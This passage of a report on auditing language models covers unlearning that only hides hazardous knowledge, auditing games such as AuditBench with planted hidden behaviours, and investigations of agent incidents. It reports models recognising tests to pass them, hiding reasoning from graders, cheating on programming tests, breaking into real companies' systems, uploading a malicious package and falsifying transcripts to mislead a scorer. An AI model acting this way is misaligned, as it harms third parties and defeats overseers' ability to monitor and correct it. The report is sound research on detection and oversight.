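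| Abliteration that leaves the gap | Gemma 2 9B, abliterated | 4.54 | 0.84 | Direction |
| Fine-tuning that changes only behaviour | DarkIdol 1.2 Uncensored | 5.45 | Preserved | Neither |

The researchers tested the scanner on each of the 14 configurations in turn, using a threshold set on the other 13. It classified 10 correctly. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 42% to 92%. The measurements are also noisy. The typical confidence interval for a gap was 3.4 standard deviations wide, enough to cover most of the difference between the first row of the table and the last.

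DarkIdol complied with 97% of harmful requests although its activations still clearly separated harmful from harmless content. Across all configurations, the size of this separation explained about 30% of the variation in compliance. The researchers used only 20 prompts per model to measure compliance, so an auditor who can run the model would learn more from sending it harmful requests than from scanning it.

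### Unlearning as a test case

Unlearning methods train a finished model to lose particular knowledge, usually because it is dangerous or private. They are a good test for audits of hidden knowledge because auditors know what the model could do before unlearning and can check whether it really lost the ability.

Shone and Dunlap tested unlearned models on WMDP-cyber, a set of 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. They concluded that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it. According to 凤凰网, some of the 23 models scored close to 25%, the score expected from guessing, when they had to pick a letter from A to D. The researchers then compared the probabilities each model gave to the text of the four answers. On the questions the models had answered correctly before unlearning, 14 of the 23 still ranked the right answer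 first most of the time.

This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because a right answer can rank first by sounding more natural than the others. Choosing questions that the original model got right favours such answers. The evidence lacks a comparison with a model that never saw the material, like the protein models that Maiwald and colleagues trained without viral sequences.

Interventions provide stronger evidence. In several models, returning a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state brought some suppressed answers back to first place. For two of the unlearning methods, the researchers removed a single direction along which unlearning had shifted the activations, and the share of right answers ranked first rose from 32–47% to 72–84%. Removing a direction adds no facts about cybersecurity, so the information that favoured those answers must still have been in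 the model.

The study found two main ways that knowledge stays hidden. In some models, cybersecurity text acts like a backdoor trigger and disrupts the computation. The methods that looked most successful on the letter test seem to work this way. In other models, the right answer forms in the middle layers and the last layers suppress it.

*Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, an earlier analysis done in a few days in 2024, found the first pattern in a method called RMU. It describes how RMU fills the residual stream with "junk" when the subject is hazardous, which makes the model incoherent. Removing the junk mostly restored coherence and recovered much, but not all, of the hazardous knowledge. The rest may have been lost, or the intervention may have been too crude to recover it.

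Further training can also recover hidden knowledge, but the auditor then has to show that the model did not simply learn the answers again. Deeb and Roger (2024) took models that had undergone unlearning, trained them on some of the facts they were supposed to have lost, and tested them on others that could not be inferred from the first set. Accuracy on the second set recovered to 88% of its level before unlearning, as 凤凰网 reports. The training did not contain those answers, so most of the knowledge must have survived.

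Prompts alone can sometimes reveal knowledge that a model appears to lack. A Microsoft Research article, *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026), describes a controlled study in which models seemed to have forgotten information under standard tests but revealed it when researchers changed the questions and used strategic prompts. The researchers recovered supposedly forgotten facts in up to 84.3% of tests, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026), though this maximum does not describe a typical case.

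Auditors can therefore ignore a low test score when they try to tell hiding from removal, and look at what happens afterwards.

| Observation | If the knowledge is hidden | If the knowledge is gone |
|---|---|---|
| The multiple-choice score falls to chance | Expected | Expected |
| The right answer still gets the highest probability | Often | No more often than in a model that never saw the material |
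| Reversing a small part of the change restores answers | Often | No |
| Training on some facts brings back unrelated ones | Often | No |
| The model relearns the material quickly | Often | About as slowly as a model that never saw it |

Some methods try to delete knowledge directly from the weights. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) breaks MLP weights down into interpretable features, identifies those related to a concept and removes them. In the best case, accuracy on the concept fell to 7.7%. This was a modest improvement over leading methods, but robustness improved by more, up to 38%. Robustness matters more to an auditor, because accuracy would also be low if the knowledge were only hidden.

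A block that hides knowledge and withstands prompting may still be enough if a company keeps the weights private, because users then cannot edit neurons or activations. The block offers little protection once the weights are public. A developer who reports that a model has "unlearned" something should state which kind of access the claim covers.

### What success and failure prove

If a model solves a problem after an auditor intervenes, it already had the ability, unless the intervention supplied the solution. Auditors can rule this out by making a random change of the same size, or by applying the same intervention to a model that lacks the ability, such as the early checkpoints in Park and colleagues' study.

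No number of failed attempts to elicit an ability proves that a model lacks it. Some of Park and colleagues' models would have failed any number of ordinary prompts for a small blue circle, but produced one after a small change to their activations.

Failure does provide some evidence, and its strength depends on how often the method finds hidden abilities that exist. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a certain hidden ability, and uses a method that finds 75% of such abilities and never raises a false alarm. If the method finds nothing, the chance falls to

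0.1 × 0.25 / (0.1 × 0.25 + 0.9) = 2.7%.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden ability, and an audit method that never gives false alarms finds nothing. If the method detects 75% of such abilities, the chance falls to 2.7%. If it detects 20%, the chance falls only to 8.2%. Auditors usually measure these detection rates on abilities that researchers planted through narrow fine-tuning. Such abilities leave unusually clear traces, so the rate for an ability that arose in ordinary training could be much closer to 20% than to 75%.

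## Testing a whole audit, and what real audits have found

Detection rates for single tools don't measure how often a whole audit succeeds, because the auditor also has to choose where to look, notice the relevant result and work out what it means. When an audit of a commercial model finds nothing, nobody can tell whether the model had nothing to find or the auditor missed something. Researchers therefore test audits by having one group train a model to have a hidden behaviour and another group, which doesn't know what the behaviour is, try to find it.

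### The first auditing game

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran the first such exercise in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They built the model that adds chocolate to recipes because it has learned to exploit the biases of reward models. Four teams investigated it without knowing its objective. Three had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective, using sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to make the model reveal information, and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could only send prompts to the model, did not find the objective.

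This doesn't show how much the internals contributed, because the winning teams also had the training data, which contained the invented study describing the biases. A fair test would have given one team the weights without the data.

Games with human teams are also hard to repeat, since a team that has learned the answer can't play again. Bricken and colleagues (2025) replaced the teams with AI agents, but the agents still had only this one model to search. An auditor who does well on one model may have been lucky, or the model may have been easy to audit.

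### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to 56 models in *AuditBench*. They trained Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4 with one of 14 hidden behaviours, making four versions for each behaviour. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in many conversations. Others depend on the situation. For example, one model slightly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but treats everyone else normally.

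Half the models learned their behaviour from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half learned from 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. Many models then admitted the behaviour when asked, so the researchers rewrote these confessions as denials and trained the models on the denials. For half the models, they also used the original confessions as examples of what not to write, which made those models confess less often.

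The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. In all 13 configurations it could chat with the model and set the model's system prompt, and in 12 of them it also had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, the agent made ten guesses, and a grading model counted the run as a success if any guess described the planted behaviour. The agent investigated each model 16 times in each configuration, for about 11,600 runs in all.

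Three of the black-box tools change the format the model writes in. Prefilling supplies the first words of the model's answer, user sampling has it write the user's next message, and text completion removes the chat format and has it continue raw text. In the assisted versions of these tools, another model writes a varied set of prompts and the agent receives all the results at once.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs, all 56 models |
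|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, assisted | 58.0% |
| User sampling, assisted | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, assisted | 51.6% |
| The same three tools, unassisted | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing agent | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

Most of the gain came from models trained on documents. With these models, assisted text completion succeeded in 87% of runs, and in 83% when the models had also been trained against their original confessions. A model trained on thousands of documents about PRISM-4 probably writes more of them when it continues raw text.

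The agent also tried five white-box tools: sparse autoencoder features, the logit lens, activation oracles, and steering along two kinds of direction. One kind came from the difference between honest and dishonest answers, and the other from the difference between openings that drew out confessions and ordinary openings. The effect of these tools depended on how the researchers had trained the model.

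| Source of the behaviour | Training against confession | White-box tools compared with chat alone |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Denials only | 46.9% against 40.2% |
| Demonstrations | Denials only | Within 1 point, at about 34% |
| Documents | Denials and penalised confessions | 3.5 points lower |
| Demonstrations | Denials and penalised confessions | 3.8 points lower |

The 46.9% is an average over all five tools, including honesty steering, which did 11 points worse than chat alone on these models. The other four tools must therefore have averaged about 51%. Activation oracles and steering towards confession were the most useful. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders helped little on any of the four types of model.

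White-box tools clearly helped the agent audit one model, but it did not need them. The model, which had been trained on documents, was sceptical of AI regulation when users asked about specific laws. With chat alone, the agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs. It succeeded in 8 runs with sparse autoencoder features, which pointed it to AI governance and criticism of government, and in 14 with activation oracles. It succeeded in 15 runs with assisted prefilling and 15 with assisted text completion, neither of which uses the model's internals. For the model that favoured Anthropic researchers, no white-box tool helped. The agent found that behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs with assisted user sampling, because the model wrote user messages that claimed the user worked at Anthropic.

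The results for white-box tools are less certain than the number of runs suggests. Each row of the second table covers 14 models, so finding the behaviour in one more model every time would raise a tool's average by 7 points, about as much as the whole gain in the first row. Sheshadri and colleagues had also used 6 of the 14 behaviours, including the scepticism about regulation, to develop their tools. They did this only on models from the first two rows, so some of the gain may come from tuning.

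AuditBench also doesn't measure false alarms, since every model in it has a planted behaviour. An agent allowed ten guesses can include flattery for every model with almost no penalty. In a real audit, someone would have to investigate all ten guesses, and there might be nothing to find.

### Why good evidence may not help the auditor

Sheshadri and colleagues tested their tools separately before giving them to the agent. Several tools produced informative output in these tests but did not help the agent, for three reasons.

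The agent often didn't use the tool, or used it badly. It didn't try unassisted text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. When it used prefilling, it often supplied an opening that the model would probably have written anyway.

Some tools also distracted the agent from approaches that would have worked. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them. Half of these agents spent their questions on ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, that agents with chat alone almost never raised. Petri helped with one behaviour, deferring to users who are wrong, which agents found in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without the summaries. But they found a strong concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, down from 60. Honesty steering misled agents more directly, because it often produced confessions to faults the models didn't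 have.

Finally, the agent sometimes had the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that returned the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder showed a feature for the input and output format of competitive programming problems, but the agent only asked general questions about puzzles and code. Agents also misread black-box evidence. Petri's summaries described a model that became increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, and agents mistook this for sycophancy.

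A more capable agent might make fewer of these mistakes, and newer tools might give it better evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found, for example, that natural language autoencoders helped agents identify the hidden motive more often in the model from the first auditing game. Until someone repeats AuditBench with stronger agents and newer tools, its ranking applies to Claude Haiku 4.5 and the tools of early 2026.

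### What planted behaviours leave open

Planted behaviours come from narrow fine-tuning, which leaves traces that are easy to read. A behaviour that emerges from varied training may be spread over many more features, and there will be no documents describing it for the model to reproduce. This should make such behaviours harder to find, both with the tools that did best on AuditBench and with white-box tools.

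Natural behaviours could be easier to find in other ways. Sheshadri and colleagues trained every model to deny its behaviour, but a model that picked up a bad habit without that training wouldn't necessarily deny it. They don't know which of their four kinds of training produces models most like future commercial ones, so they recommend testing tools on all four.

A planted behaviour also has a written definition, so a grader can check the auditor's guess against it. In a real audit, people may disagree about whether the auditor has found a fault or described its cause correctly. AuditBench has a mild version of this problem. Llama had quirks before the researchers trained it, and an agent that reports one of them may be right about the model but still fail the test.

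### White-box findings before release

Developers publish results from their own audits in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes a white-box test from the card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In 100 scenarios designed to tempt it, the model never took the misaligned action, but in more than 80% of them it said it suspected a test. Anthropic's researchers then steered the model away from directions associated with this suspicion, such as the one that separates statements that a scenario is made up from statements that it is real. The model then mentioned tests less often. It took the misaligned action in 0% to 5% of cases under most settings, and in up to 8% or 9% with some directions. Steering with random directions had neither effect.

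Smith and the rest of Google DeepMind's interpretability team conclude that Sonnet 4.5 chose the most ethical action in order to pass, so the tests measured whether it could recognise a test, not whether it was aligned. According to Henry, Anthropic thinks that recognising a test mostly reminded the model of its principles. The experiment fits both accounts, because it shows that suspecting a test reduced the model's misbehaviour but not why. Even the worst misbehaviour rate was no higher than the previous model's, which was roughly 11%. Still, the behavioural score of zero was misleading, and Anthropic needed access to the activations to show by how much.

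Later cards describe what models represent while they misbehave. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, summarises the findings for Claude Mythos Preview. Features related to concealment and strategic manipulation were active while the model took actions it should not have taken. In one training episode, the model reasoned internally about how to hide its actions from the grader but left this out of its written reasoning, so a monitor that reads only that text would have missed it. Nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions of the model.

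In its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that interpretability analyses indicate it is aware that these actions are transgressive. A feature for wrongdoing can be active because a model recognises that an action is forbidden, which is a fairly modest kind of awareness. Testing whether that recognition influenced the model's choice requires an intervention.

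In July, Anthropic learned that Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during tests, which it had not expected despite these warnings. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents.

It kept the rating at "low" for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees with the rating but thinks such risk assessments rest largely on impressions. According to the new card, Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which is a reason to rely more on white-box methods.

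### Did Claude believe it was in a simulation?

*An Alignment Assessment of Recent Cybersecurity Incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) covers four incidents from tests in which the model had to break into a fictional company's computers. According to the prompts, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected.

In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and the model used login details leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. Anthropic said in July that Claude appeared to have attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the exercise. The company now regrets making such a strong claim based on what the model wrote.

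Anthropic tested the claim by questioning the model at many points in the transcript, rerunning the model on edited evidence, and examining its activations. The lens in the table measures how similar an activation is to the average activation before a given word.

| Test | Result for Mythos 5 |
|---|---|
| Show each tool result to a separate copy of the model, without context | The copies judged 79% to come from real systems; the original reasoning clearly did so for 1% of actions |
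| Ask the model during the run about real-world harm | It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers, and in 27% when told that the answer was private |
| Add evidence that the internet was real | It wrote more often that the internet might be real, but carried on about as often |
| State outright that the host was real | It never uploaded the package by the original route; in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so |
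| Apply the lens for words such as "probably" | Raised at 11.6% of token positions in sentences calling the environment simulated, and at 8.2% in a matched control |
| Describe the activations with a natural language autoencoder | Descriptions indicated a real environment for 44 of the 234 actions (19%) where the reasoning called it simulated |

Only the last two tests needed the model's internals, and their results are weak. The lens found a small difference. Anthropic reports the 19% without a comparable rate from a run in which the environment really was simulated. Some of the descriptions are also ambiguous. One mentions that "a real Stripe Checkout page" had loaded, which could just mean that the page worked.

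The autoencoder's descriptions also repeatedly suggested rationalisation in 103 of 2,430 answers (4%) in which the model said that its actions were harmless. Anthropic says that these descriptions, such as "building a justification for continuing", may simply summarise the text, because the model was writing an argument for continuing.

A second incident involved an unreleased research model that spent a long time testing whether its internet was real and wrongly concluded that the internet was a replica. When asked what it would do if the targets were certainly real, the model said in 225 of 300 answers that it would not proceed. In 210 of those 225, it then continued anyway, usually by arguing that the targets were simulated. The autoencoder showed a stable sign of rationalisation in 10 of the 210. Anthropic found no such sign in answers where the model accepted that the targets were real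 and stopped. If those were the remaining 15 answers, though, a sign that occurred at the same rate of 10 in 210 would still be absent from all 15 about half the time.

Anthropic calls the white-box results inconclusive on their own. Its main conclusions, that the model interpreted evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly, rest on the questioning and the reruns. In one of the more informative experiments, Anthropic added a reminder of the task's limits. The model stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when three of its own turns followed it. This suggests that it kept going partly because it had already started.

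So far, reading the internals of Mythos 5 has added a hint that the model had doubts it didn't write down. Such hints could be more useful for monitoring. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after a run. They would have missed the PyPI incident because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block actions, did catch this behaviour. A probe on the activations might be less easily misled, but the assessment does not test one.

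### An investigation that relied on transcripts

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated with Redwood Research, a safety research group. They spent six days at OpenAI and used about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board as evidence, according to Henry. METR concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

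This conclusion about motive depends on transcripts that the agents had reason to alter. They expected a scorer to read the transcripts and looked for ways to edit or delete them. METR found successful, small-scale falsification in about 7% of the transcripts it checked and could not rule out having missed better attempts.

The investigators could not question the main model involved, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. Without the model, nobody can recompute its activations from the transcripts. Henry found no mention of activations or interpretability in METR's 91 pages or OpenAI's 51-page report, and argues that the model seemed impossible to interpret because nobody had examined its internals. This may be too optimistic, because white-box methods gave only weak evidence about a single Claude model whose transcript Anthropic had in full, and this incident involved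 many agents over a long period. But with a working copy of the model, investigators could at least have questioned it and rerun edited transcripts, the most useful kind of experiment in Anthropic's investigation.

Henry also points out that OpenAI's monitor of written reasoning wasn't running at the time. OpenAI says the monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Turning on this monitor would have done more to prevent this incident than better interpretability tools.

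Outsiders can check only part of either investigation. Anthropic published the full transcript of the PyPI incident, so anyone can dispute Anthropic's interpretation of the model's reasoning, but nobody can repeat the lens and autoencoder tests without the model's weights. Henry suggests running a smaller open model on the same inputs and reading its activations instead, but that would show only how the smaller model represents the text.

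Anthropic has also signed an agreement for METR to investigate its incidents. For an initial eight weeks, METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who may share confidential information. Anthropic's summary of the terms does not mention weights or activations. If METR doesn't get access to them, only Anthropic will be able to check its white-box findings.

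### Where the effort should go

When Google DeepMind's interpretability team turned towards practical problems, it regretted how it had studied sparse autoencoders in 2024. Smith and the rest of the team explain that they had measured reconstruction error and sparsity, which taught them little about whether the autoencoders were useful. They learned much more from testing how well classifiers built on autoencoder features generalised. They now want each project to have a proxy task, an objective test on which success would be evidence of progress towards safer AI.

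One critic commented on the team's post that researchers can rarely predict how a major discovery will be useful, citing Newton and Darwin. Others replied that most progress comes from small steps. Auditors have to decide now which tools to trust, though the critic may be right about basic science. AuditBench, a proxy task, showed weaknesses in tools that had looked good in separate tests.

Anthropic's team has since moved in a similar direction. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of how models work. It now gives more weight to research that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, especially monitoring for misalignment that models don't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. Lindsey's two main reasons are that models' written reasoning is becoming less informative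 and that investigations of incidents often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. The team also continues basic research on how models think and generalise.

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that laws and guidelines increasingly call for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives and can't cause a catastrophe, while outside evaluators usually have only behavioural access. They compared the access each of 21 governance instruments presupposes with the access evaluators can routinely get, and call the difference the audit gap. Among their seven main examples, California's SB-53 has the widest gap. It addresses catastrophic risk, as an earlier bill did, but drops that bill's requirement for an outside safety assessment.

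Their central argument is that if a model with a hidden objective would pass every test just as a harmless one would, no number of passes makes the objective less likely. The argument is valid, but real models may not conceal their objectives that well. On AuditBench, black-box tools found more than half of the hidden behaviours in models trained to deny them, and the white-box tools did worse.

Some of the evidence Seth and Sankarapu cite for white-box methods is weaker than it looks, though they don't claim these methods can already fill the gap. They cite the first auditing game, but the winning teams also had the training data. They also cite probes that detected 95% to 99% of deceptive answers at a 1% false positive rate, but other lie-detection probes have failed after researchers removed shortcuts the probes could rely on, such as whether the model was obeying an instruction.

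Their proposals are modest. They want laws to limit the weight given to behavioural evidence, and they want developers who already give evaluators early access to models to let them also use probes, activation patching and comparisons of models before and after training. They accept that behavioural tests are often adequate for narrower questions, such as demographic bias. The access they ask for would be worthwhile even if the tools remain unreliable, because outsiders could then check developers' own white-box claims.

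### What an audit report should state

An audit report should contain enough detail for another auditor to repeat the work and for a reader to see how broadly its conclusions apply.

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Claim | The behaviour or information in question, the definition used to label cases, and whether the claim is one of presence, use, ability or absence |
| Access | The exact model version; whether the auditor had activations, weights, training data and earlier checkpoints; anything the developer refused |
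| Inputs | How many, from where, in which languages and of what length; whether the model seemed to recognise them as tests |
| Layers | The layers and token positions examined, how the auditor chose them, and how much any dictionary failed to reconstruct |
| Error rates | Detection rate on known cases and false positive rate on clean models or ordinary use, with the number of cases behind each |
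| Failed checks | Controls that the method did not pass, interventions that had no effect, and tools that the auditor tried and dropped |
| Not examined | Parts of the model, kinds of input and kinds of behaviour that the audit left out |

An audit report should give the error rates next to the main finding. Suppose a probe detected 46 of 50 planted cases of deception and flagged 12 of 4,000 transcripts from a clean model, a false positive rate of 0.3%. On 10,000 transcripts from the model under audit, it flags 34, and reviewers find no deception in any of them. At that false positive rate, about 30 false alarms are expected, so the 34 flags are no sign of a problem. If the probe detects natural cases at the same rate as planted ones, the true rate of deception on such inputs is below about 0.03%, with 95% confidence. If it detects only a fifth of natural cases, the limit rises to 0.15%.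 A report that gives both limits and the assumption behind each is more useful than one that declares the model honest.

Auditors have an incentive to leave out failed checks, because failures make the successful tools look less impressive. But an auditor who tries 13 tools and reports only the best one will overstate how well it works. The report should list all 13 and give the chosen tool's results on models that weren't used to choose it.

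The auditor should list specifically what they didn't examine. For example, if the developer did not provide the version of the model from before safety training, the report should state that the auditor could not compare it with the version from after.
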